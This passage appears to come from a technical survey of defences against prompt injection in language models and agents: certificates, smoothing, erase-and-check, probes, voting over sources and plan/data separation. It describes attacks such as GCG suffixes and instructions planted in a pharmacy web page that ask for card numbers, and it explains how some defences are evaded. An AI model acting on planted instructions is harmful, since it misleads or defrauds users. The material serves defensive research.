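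Engineers already use the constant K this way for image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the highest score exceeds the second-highest by m, no change to the input smaller than m/(K√2) can alter the verdict. With m = 0.6, this radius is 0.42 for K = 1 and 0.0042 for K = 100. The certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so a classifier that confidently mistakes a planted instruction for harmless text will make the same mistake throughout the certified radius.

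Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. For example, suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, s and −s. The first token attends equally to all three, so its output is their average, 0. If its vector moves slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards s and away from −s, and the output rises. With the simplest choice of weights, the output changes as fast as the input when s = 1, 67 times as fast when s = 10 and 6,667 times as fast when s = 100.

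Rescaling rules out such long vectors. For n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, and with attention restricted to earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues prove that

K ≤ √3 · v · √(a²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where v and a measure how far the layer's trained weights can stretch a vector. If v, a and R are all 1, the bound is about 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000.

Castin and colleagues also measured how sensitive BERT and GPT-2, two older models, are to small changes, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. Sensitivity mostly grew with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 100 times as long would be about three times as sensitive, compared with ten times under square-root growth. They reached square-root growth with specially constructed vectors, which an attacker limited to text may be unable to produce. But trained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded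 that rate on real text, apparently because the lengths of its vectors varied with the length of the passage.

A bound that holds only near one input can be tighter. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025) derive one in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that depends on how attention is distributed across tokens. The rescaling step is a separate problem because, as Brau and colleagues note, its standard version, layer normalisation, amplifies changes without limit as the entries of a token's vector become nearly equal.

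These constants also compare sequences of equal length, but a web page adds vectors to the context. To apply them, a designer needs a reference page as long as the real one. In the pharmacy example, this could be the same 2,000-token page with a harmless 15-token sentence in place of the planted line. If each of the 15 vectors differs by 1.41, the total distance between the pages is 1.41 × √15, or about 5.5. With v, a and R at 1, Castin and colleagues' bound is K ≤ 110, which allows the layer's output to change by up to about 600. Even for one layer, this is weaker than the trivial bound of 2 × √2,000, or about 89, which holds because each of the 2,000 output vectors has length at most 1.

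### Transformers trained to react less

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. An ordinary transformer layer adds the result of its computation to its input, so it can double distances even if the computation itself never increases them. Over 32 such layers, the bound on the increase is a factor of 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the constant small during training by replacing the addition with a weighted average, removing the rescaling, scaling down the attention scores and capping the weights after every step. The table shows how often their 145-million-parameter models correctly predicted the next token of web text.

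| Proven upper limit on K | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 10^264 | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary training) | 39.4% |

The model with the limit of 10^264 needed four times as much training text to match the ordinary model. On a much easier task, a two-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare reached 60 per cent with K kept below 2.

At K = 10^264, a score margin of 0.6 gives a certified radius of about 10^−265, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can represent. Even the limit of 10 on K excludes little. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the largest change at any one token, and they cap each token's starting vector at size 1. Replacing a single token can therefore change the input by up to 2, and the bound allows the output to change by up to 20, which is more than the largest activation they recorded in that model,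 14.

Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bounds are loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the 10^264 bound exceeded 160, while the ordinary model reached 148,480, so the true constant may be far smaller than the proven one. But a certificate requires a proof, and results on ordinary text don't show what an attacker's text would do.

More recent work has not closed the gap. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design transformers with a built-in limit on K and prove that they can approximate any function in a class with the same kind of limit. Their result concerns what such models could represent, not how well they learn language. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certificates to billion-parameter image models, but does so by leaving out attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer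 with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

A small constant may not even be desirable for text. "Always ask for the card number" and "Never ask for the card number" differ by one word but require opposite behaviour. A model can follow both instructions only if changing one word can change its output substantially. An image classifier doesn't need to react to changes that people can't see.

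### Counting edits

*AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another, which requires no vectors. Appending a 20-token string is therefore a disturbance of size 20 for every model. But the certificates in *CluCERT* (2025) count only replaced tokens, so they don't apply to appended text.

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier against a limited number of edits. In the version that AdaptDel builds on, an algorithm deletes each token with probability p, runs the classifier on the rest, and repeats this many times. Each label's score is the share of trials that produce it.

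Suppose an attacker has replaced r tokens. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all of them, and what is left could just as well have come from the original text. The two texts can get different scores only because of the remaining cases, so

change in score ≤ 1 − p^r

which is the bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses. The same reasoning covers r inserted tokens. Even if the original verdict was unanimous, the certificate holds only while p^r is above one half.

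| Share of tokens deleted | Tokens left of a 40-token message, on average | Most edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 |
| 95% | 2 | 13 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 68 |

The software has to delete more than 95 per cent of the tokens to certify 15 edits. This leaves about two tokens of a 40-token message, too few for most classifiers to judge it.

For planted instructions, certifying that a "harmless" verdict will survive insertions would be worse than failing to certify it. Suppose the pharmacy's clean page had a certified verdict of "harmless" that no 15 inserted tokens could change. The planted line is about 15 tokens long, so the classifier would be guaranteed to miss it. A certificate helps only when the text is already harmful and the attacker inserts something to hide that.

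### Erasing the attacker's string

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give a certificate that works only in this direction. They consider harmful requests followed by adversarial suffixes, such as those GCG finds. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. Erase-and-check flags the message if the filter flags any version.

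If the suffix has at most d tokens, one of the versions is exactly the original request, so the filter checks the request without the suffix, whatever the suffix contains. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, this takes at most 21 checks. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^102 such suffixes, and the guarantee covers all of them without requiring that any be tested.

The theorem states that, for every suffix of at most d tokens,

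share of harmful requests flagged with the suffix ≥ share the filter flags without it

An operator can compute the certified detection rate from plain harmful requests, without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues did this with requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92 per cent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, flagged all 120 of its test requests. When they used the same DistilBERT filter alone, without the certified procedure, GCG suffixes of only 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

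The certificate covers the filter's verdict on a request that the filter flags as harmful in its plain form. It doesn't limit what the language model does with a message that passes. If an attacker rewords the request, the result is a new plain request, which the filter may or may not flag. The AdvBench requests are blunt and short, between 8 and 33 tokens, and one is for a tutorial on making a bomb.

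A filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100 per cent, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms. With d = 20, about 97 per cent of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98 per cent with DistilBERT. These figures could have been lower, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the procedure would flag 19 per cent of harmless messages. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short and incomplete.

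An operator can't enforce the limit of d tokens because they can't tell where the attacker's request ends and the suffix begins. But the number of checks grows only in proportion to d, so the operator can set d to the length of the message. A 2,000-token message then needs about 2,000 checks, and the guarantee holds for any suffix that fits in the message. The extra checks could produce more false alarms, however.

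The remaining restriction is on where the attacker puts the string. Kumar and colleagues have versions for other positions with the same certified detection rates, but the number of checks rises steeply. For a 2,000-token text and d = 20, these versions require roughly the following numbers of checks.

| Where the attacker's tokens may be | Checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 40,000 |
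| In two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | 800 million |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | more than 10^47 |

Even for prompts of about 14 tokens, the version for scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with six erased tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds with two. A faster variant, tested in the suffix case, checks only a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90 per cent of the GCG attacks but carries no guarantee.

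In the pharmacy example, the planted line is the harmful text, and the adversarial string would be something the attacker adds to disguise it. If the filter flags the page with the undisguised line, the version for one block guarantees that it will also flag the page after the attacker inserts up to 20 more tokens in one place. The certificate guarantees nothing if the filter fails to flag the page when the undisguised line appears among the opening hours.

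Kumar and colleagues don't certify that harmless text will pass, because a user has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. But a rival of the pharmacy might want to make a harmless page look harmful, since a sentence in a posted review could make assistants discard the page.

Erase-and-check certifies more than smoothing does because it needs only one shortened version to be flagged. Kumar and colleagues calculated that requiring a majority to be flagged would limit the certificate to suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 when d is 20, because each token of the suffix adds another version that the attacker has influenced.

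### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM protects the language model's answer rather than a filter's classification. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes some randomly chosen characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the answers are harmless, it returns a harmless one. The idea is that GCG suffixes stop working when a few characters are changed.

Let g be the probability that an altered copy gets a harmless answer. The original certificate, which also appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is the probability that at least half of the N copies get one. With ten copies, the certificate is 95 per cent for g = 0.7 and 99.99 per cent for g = 0.9, but 37 per cent for g = 0.4.

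The certificate is therefore only as good as the value of g. The original proof assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two older models with seven billion parameters each, and found that the success rate falls quickly but doesn't reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

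success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives 4.4 per cent after six changes and never drops below 1.3 per cent.

They replace the old assumption with a weaker one: after k or more changes, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the software changes 24 at random. At least six of these fall in the suffix 98 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.05, g is then at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93 per cent. They recommend ten copies for a target of 95 per cent, but by their formula ten copies give more than 99.99 per cent.

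That calculation is valid only if the 5 per cent holds for each suffix separately, but the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. If one suffix in twenty survived every alteration and the others survived none, the average would still be 5 per cent, but voting would not stop the survivors, and the true protection would be 95 per cent. An attacker who could test suffixes in advance would send only the survivors, reducing the protection to zero.

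Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies, and they warn that their curves may not carry over to other attacks or models. They report that PAIR, which writes its jailbreaks in ordinary language, withstands more changes than GCG. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, points out that SmoothLLM and erase-and-check are certified only for attacks that sit in the expected place, and that SmoothLLM's certificate also requires the attack to break easily. Against other attacks, the system relies on whatever resistance the model itself has. A plain instruction doesn't break easily, since a model can still read it with typos, as in "Ask teh visitor for thier card numbr".

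### Training inside a ball of vectors

Developers can also train a model to withstand bounded disturbances, without certifying the result. Searching for adversarial strings during training is slow because text is discrete. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by changing the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in the input to the first layer. In the method described in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), the software adds a vector of length at most ε to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, choosing the vectors to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. The model then learns to give a harmless answer anyway. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) applies such training to large language models and reports that earlier research had used it mostly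 on models like BERT.

The limit ε is a true disturbance bound, and the gradient helps find strong disturbances within it quickly, but the search only approximates the worst one. Brau and colleagues explain that adversarial training therefore minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and that only tests with known attacks can show how robust the model has become.

Real attack strings don't literally fit inside such a ball, because the method moves the vectors of tokens already in the request and adds no new ones. A 20-token GCG suffix more than doubles the length of an average AdvBench request, which has 16 tokens. Kumar and colleagues rule out several older text defences because those defences assume small changes.

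A developer could get around the difference in length by putting 20 placeholder tokens after the request and perturbing those as well, but choosing ε would still be a problem. If ε is smaller than the distance between any two tokens' embeddings, the ball contains no text except the original. If ε is larger than all these distances, the ball contains every text of that length, including questions about opening hours, and a model trained to refuse throughout the ball would have to refuse them all. For values in between, the ball includes only some substitutions, depending on which embeddings happen to lie close together.

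The ball also contains many vectors that no text produces. These can be more powerful than text, like the free vectors in Jiang and Haghtalab's experiment on GPT-2. Training against them may therefore help against real strings that have similar effects inside the model, even if those strings lie outside the ball. Developers can confirm this only for the strings they test.

Measuring the disturbance as a shift in the hidden state at a later layer removes the problem of unequal lengths. When a model refuses a harmful request, the request produces a hidden state that can serve as the center of a ball of radius δ. An attack string that works moves the state to a point from which the model gives a harmful answer, so any ball large enough to cover the attack also contains a harmful point. As long as any such string exists, no radius can both cover the attacks and exclude harm. Further training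 can make the known strings fail, but someone then has to find a new radius and show that it covers the strings nobody has tried.

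## Retrieved documents and tool results in agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service, and reading what they return. Text planted in these results can do more damage than text planted in a chat, because the agent can act on it. The most important distance is between what the agent does after reading the text and what it would have done without it.

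### One step of an agent

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, describe the agent's loop formally. The context x starts with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. In round k the model chooses an action a_k, which is either a tool call or a decision to stop. Software runs the tool, which returns a text y_k and may also change something in the outside world. The software then adds both to the context:

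x_k = x_(k−1) followed by a_k and y_k

Suppose the user in the pharmacy example also wants the assistant to email the closing time to their sister. In a clean run, the assistant searches, reads the page, sends the email and stops. In an attacked run, the page contains the planted line, and the assistant uses the email to ask the sister for her card number.

Wen and colleagues compare the trace of a clean run, τ, with the trace τ′ of a run for the same request in which one tool result contains planted instructions. They say that an injection occurs when

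Δ(τ, τ′) > 0

where Δ measures how far the two runs diverge in their actions or tool results. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the tainted result already differs from the clean one even if the agent ignores the planted line. Two clean runs can also diverge, since the model samples its words at random. And Δ doesn't measure harm. A run that pays the right amount into the wrong account may differ from the clean run in a single argument of a single call.

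The definition still separates two kinds of damage. Planted text can change which tools the agent calls, which Wen and colleagues call control-flow manipulation. It can also leave the choice of tools unchanged but corrupt the data passed to them, which is data-flow manipulation, as in the email to the sister.

Planted text also stays in the context after the agent has read it, so the model processes it again before every later action. In the jump example for input-to-state safety, the state could recover between jumps, but here the cause of the jump remains. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a test set with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The table shows how often attacks on an undefended agent succeeded, by when the agent first read the planted text.

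| Length of the run | Read in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 15.9% | 0% | | |
| 3 rounds | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | |
| 4 rounds | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

Early injections are clearly more dangerous, but part of the pattern may come from how the runs are sorted. Most attacks need at least one more tool call after the agent reads the planted text. If run length counts the calls the agent actually made, an attack can hardly succeed when the agent reads the text in the last round, and successful attacks make runs longer.

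### Results that an agent should act on

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAISED* why training a model to ignore all instructions in tool results fails, though it would be the simplest way to make Δ zero. Tool results may contain legitimate instructions, such as a notice that the user must enter a code sent to their inbox to confirm a change. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help from the user. The undefended model fetches the code from the inbox and completes the change, while a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code.

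They therefore define the disturbance as the planted string alone. Let x be the clean context and x̃ the same context with the string inserted into a tool result. The goal is

behaviour of the defended model on x̃ = behaviour of the original model on x

"Behaviour" here means the joint probability that the user's task and the attacker's task both succeed. The defended model may still react as strongly as before to everything else in the tool result.

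To train for this, Dhouib and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model solve tasks in clean contexts and record its next-token probabilities. A second copy learns to reproduce these probabilities whether or not the context contains a planted string. Many of the training tasks require following legitimate guidance from a tool. The table gives results for Gemma 4 12B. AgentDyn is a test set of more open-ended tasks, in which outside content can include instructions the agent has to follow.

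| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks done, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done, no attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 (a filter) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ (earlier training method) | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
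| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ stops attacks about as well as RAISED, but on AgentDyn it lowers ordinary performance by 16 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for RAISED. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to separate planted instructions from useful ones. They don't establish a bound, because training only brings the two sides of the equation close together on the training examples. The tests also cover only static attacks, which use strings chosen without regard to the defended model.

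Many other defences have not faced this kind of test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that most benchmarks use tasks fully specified by the user's prompt. A defence can do well on such tasks by suppressing whatever the tools return. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, in which the agent must read something, such as a configuration file, to find out what to do next. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

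### Measuring the shift inside the model

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) measured the disturbance caused by outside text. They recorded the hidden state of the last token twice, first after the model had read only the user's task and again after it had also read the outside text. Both times they added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The difference between the two vectors is the shift the text caused, plus any incidental differences due to its topic and length.

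Their data pair a user's question with a paragraph, often from Wikipedia, and half the paragraphs contain a second task that the user didn't set. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to use the shift to tell the two halves apart. The extra tasks in the training set were all harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test set also included jailbreaks and malicious requests.

They report the probe's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned text above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the best layer, the probe reached at least 0.99 on all six models. For Mistral 7B, the AUC rose from 0.70 at the first layer to 0.999 near the end, so the signal doesn't depend only on which words the text contains.

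Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether the probe merely detects questions. They compared paragraphs that tell the model to answer a question with paragraphs that contain the same question as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering"). The AUC was 0.58 at an early layer of Phi-3 3.8B and 0.997 at a later one. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, code and subtly worded injections, the probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

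A second type of probe turns the shift into a distance, which looks more like a disturbance bound. For Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean texts (standard deviation 0.19) and 1.35 for plainly worded injections (standard deviation 0.17). Software could discard every text with a distance above 0.93, which is two standard deviations above the clean average. If the distances followed normal distributions, this rule would discard about 2 per cent of clean texts and miss fewer than 1 per cent of these injections. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 0.20 and 0.67, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.23. Under the same assumption, a cutoff set the same way would miss about 14 per cent of the injections.

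Such a rule would enforce a limit on every text it lets through, whoever wrote it, but no theorem connects the distance to what the agent does next. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances whether or not the model went on to carry out the planted task. Some jailbreaks also had smaller distances than short harmless instructions, possibly because the jailbreaks' length dilutes the signal. The distance indicates that the model has registered an extra instruction. This is useful for detection but doesn't limit the harm an undetected instruction can do.

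### Later tests of the probes

Agents take many steps, so researchers have since trained probes on whole runs. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that a probe trained on little data seems to learn shortcuts that hold only for its training set, and that more data helps it generalize.

More data can't remove a shortcut that also works on the test set. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a shortcut by building a classifier from seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without using the model itself. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test on AgentDojo, where the clean examples come from other moments of attacked runs and so differ from the poisoned ones in much more than the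 injection.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the planted text. A probe trained in the standard way flagged 80 per cent of the clean twins. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks. The table shows the effect on one type of classifier, as medians over six open models.

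| Share flagged | Same applications, standard data | Same applications, with added data | New applications, standard data | New applications, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notices formatted like attacks | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to human readers | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

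Using the better data removes most false alarms, but the probe then misses 42 per cent of plainly worded attacks in unfamiliar applications at its default threshold. An operator can lower the threshold to catch more of them, but this also causes more false alarms.

These results don't refute those of Abdelnabi and colleagues, who hold the conversation fixed by subtracting the state before the text from the state after it. They also tested longer clean documents to rule out an effect of length. The shortcut mostly affects probes that read a single state in the middle of a run.

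Attackers who adapt to a published defence can often weaken it severely. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), the share of injections that one activation probe caught fell by about half under adaptive attack. However, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports that the signal it studied remained easy to read under such attacks.

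### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports the largest recent test, a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. About 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

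Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is high for someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63 per cent.

Success rates also depend on what the attacker wants. Most benchmarks use fixed goals unrelated to the user's task, such as making an assistant advertise a product in a summary. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what they call near-target injection, where the attacker wants an answer that looks right but contains an error or something harmful. In one example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and the attacker plants text to make the announcement give the time as 11 a.m.

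They generated such attacks from correct answers, fixed them in advance and allowed three attempts per task for each type of attack. The instructions contained no wording meant to make them more persuasive. The first three columns cover tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, and the last two cover agents in AgentDojo.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer | Agent, unrelated goal | Agent, incorrect action |
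|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% |

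Developers trained Meta-SecAlign to resist prompt injections, but it still gave the attacker's wrong answer in more than a third of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never followed injected instructions unrelated to the task, but it gave a planted wrong answer a third of the time.

Some of the difference comes from how the attacks were tested. The program that wrote the attacks was given the user's request and a correct answer. Someone who plants text on a public page normally would not have either. In the agent tests, a near-target attack counted as successful if the agent made the specified call, while an unrelated attack had to pass the benchmark's check on the result. Some of the errors are also minor, such as scheduling a payment one day late.

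The results are nevertheless a problem for any disturbance bound based on how far the output moves. Gong and colleagues describe near targets as outcomes that are within a distance ε of a correct one but still break a requirement of the task. A small error in the truck's acceleration does little damage, but a payment instruction with two digits of the account number changed sends all the money to the wrong person, even though it is very close to the correct instruction.

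### Counting corrupted sources

Some defences limit the disturbance without measuring any text. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that an attacker controls at most a certain number of the retrieved passages. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software then combines the answers.

A simple vote shows why this helps. Suppose a search returns ten passages about when a pharmacy closes on Saturdays. Seven lead to "one o'clock", two to "six o'clock", and one gives no answer. An attacker who takes over m passages can remove at most m votes from the leading answer and give at most m to the runner-up.

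| Passages the attacker controls | Fewest votes for "one o'clock" | Most votes for "six o'clock" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The winner can't change as long as its lead is greater than 2m, where m is the number of bad passages. Here the lead is 5, so two bad passages can't change the winner, however long or cleverly written they are. An operator who sees a lead of 5 and knows that at most two passages are bad can also conclude that the winner would have been the same without the attack.

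The guarantee depends on keeping the passages apart. If a language model read all ten answers and wrote a summary, a planted instruction in one of them could influence the whole summary. Ordinary software therefore has to count the answers, which is easy for a closing time but harder for free text, where two correct answers rarely match word for word. The method also needs ten runs of the model instead of one. It fails on questions that no single passage can answer, such as which of two pharmacies closes later when each passage describes only one of them.

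An operator can't easily verify m. If each passage were bad with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, more than two of the ten would be bad only about 1 per cent of the time. But the passages may not be independent, because one person can publish many pages and write them so that they all rank highly for the same question. Accepting only one passage per website would make such an attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

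Agents also often have only one source, so they can't take a vote across several. The pharmacy's own page may be the only one with the right hours, and an agent that has to read a colleague's latest email has only that email to use.

### Separating the plan from the data

Another kind of bound limits what a text may influence, whatever it contains. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted texts and extracts the items the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

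If the user asks the agent to email a pharmacy's closing time to their sister, the program might have four lines: search for the pharmacy, extract the closing time from the page, look up the sister's address in the user's contacts, and send the time to that address. The first model writes these lines before the agent retrieves any page, so an instruction planted in a page can't add another.

Injected text can still change the extracted value. If the second model returns "six o'clock, and please reply with your card number", the program will put the whole string into the email. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. One policy could require that an email address come from the user or the user's contacts, and another could forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it. *CaMeLoT* builds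 on this with temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify some properties of a plan before the plan runs.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves the property behind such designs, called noninterference. Let T be the values that the system labels as trusted, given a request x and an untrusted text y. Then for any two texts y and y′

T(x, y) = T(x, y′)

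The text has no effect on these values, so they don't need an estimated δ. This holds for every text an attacker could write, because the proof depends on how the program passes values along, not on how the language model reacts. The proof doesn't cover values labelled untrusted, such as the closing time.

The guarantee has a downside, and estimates of its size differ. Wen and colleagues compared several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

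| Design | Tasks done, no attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 0.8% |

By this measure, CaMeL completes fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to systems of several cooperating agents, describes the loss in task completion on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing code and plans. Both assessments may be right, since a weak model will write more plans that fail. Wen and colleagues were also promoting a competing design.

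Better planning won't help with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. A plan can include fetching a confirmation code if the planner knows that the website will require one, but it can't include the steps of an installation guide that nobody has opened yet. The text has to influence the control flow in these tasks, so a design that sets this influence to zero can't complete them.

### Typed answers

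AgentSys is more flexible because the main agent can choose its next action based on earlier results, though it never sees their raw text. Before each tool call, it declares which fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address, both as strings. A separate worker agent reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. If the worker tries to make a further call that could change something, such as sending a message, another model first compares that call with the user's request.

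The size of the remaining channel depends on the field types. If the only field is a closing time and the software accepts only full and half hours, the page can produce 48 values. A developer could test the agent's next action for each, and the results would hold for any page anyone might write. A free string of 40 ordinary characters has about 10^79 possible values, too many to test, and is long enough to hold an instruction such as "Ask the visitor for their card number".

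Wen and colleagues acknowledge that string fields can still carry an attacker's text. The declared types in their design only guide the worker, and the main agent accepts any valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), so it could receive a string where the declared type is a number. The low success rates in the table come from experiments, and AgentSys has no theorem like the one for noninterference. Stricter software could enforce narrow types, but many tasks need names, addresses or whole paragraphs.

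Narrow types also don't prevent near-target attacks. With 48 permitted values, the page can't make the assistant ask for a card number, but it can make the assistant say the pharmacy closes at nine when it closes at six. That error is a nuisance, but a wrong dose from a medical website could pass the same kind of check and injure someone.

### A number held to a range

Typed outputs come closest to an ordinary disturbance bound when the output is a number that controls a machine. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes, while the controller itself reacts within milliseconds. They write the model's setting as

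θ = θ* + e

where θ* is the ideal setting and e is the model's error. If the controller's command changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ, the error disturbs the command by at most L times the size of e. The theory of bounded disturbances then applies as usual.

Suppose a language model reads traffic reports and chooses a truck's target speed, and the cruise controller commands an acceleration of 0.4 times the target minus the present speed. Software limits the target to between 15 and 20 metres per second. If the ideal target also lies in this range, the model's error is at most 5 metres per second, so the acceleration command is off by at most 2 metres per second squared. These bounds hold even if a planted traffic report fully controls the model's output.

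Because the truck's safety filter comes after the cruise controller, a bad target speed makes the journey slower or less comfortable but not unsafe. The disturbance bound δ then needs to cover only the lag of the engine and brakes.

This protection disappears if the language model is allowed to change the safety rule. Du and Chan list constraints among the settings that such models choose. If a planted report could cause the model to reduce the required gap to 2 metres at every speed, the filter would correctly enforce a gap that is far too small. An engineer has to prevent the model from changing h.

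Without a range or a filter, the analysis has no bound on the disturbance to use. Du and Chan treat false outputs as bounded disturbances in their general scheme, but they later write that the error is not yet bounded, because a language model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. They found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop, and call their own argument a design template rather than a theorem.

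The truck also has an advantage over most assistants, because its margin comes from a sensor that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and no traffic report can change that measurement. An assistant that judges whether an email is safe to send usually has to rely on another model's interpretation of text, some of which the attacker may have written.
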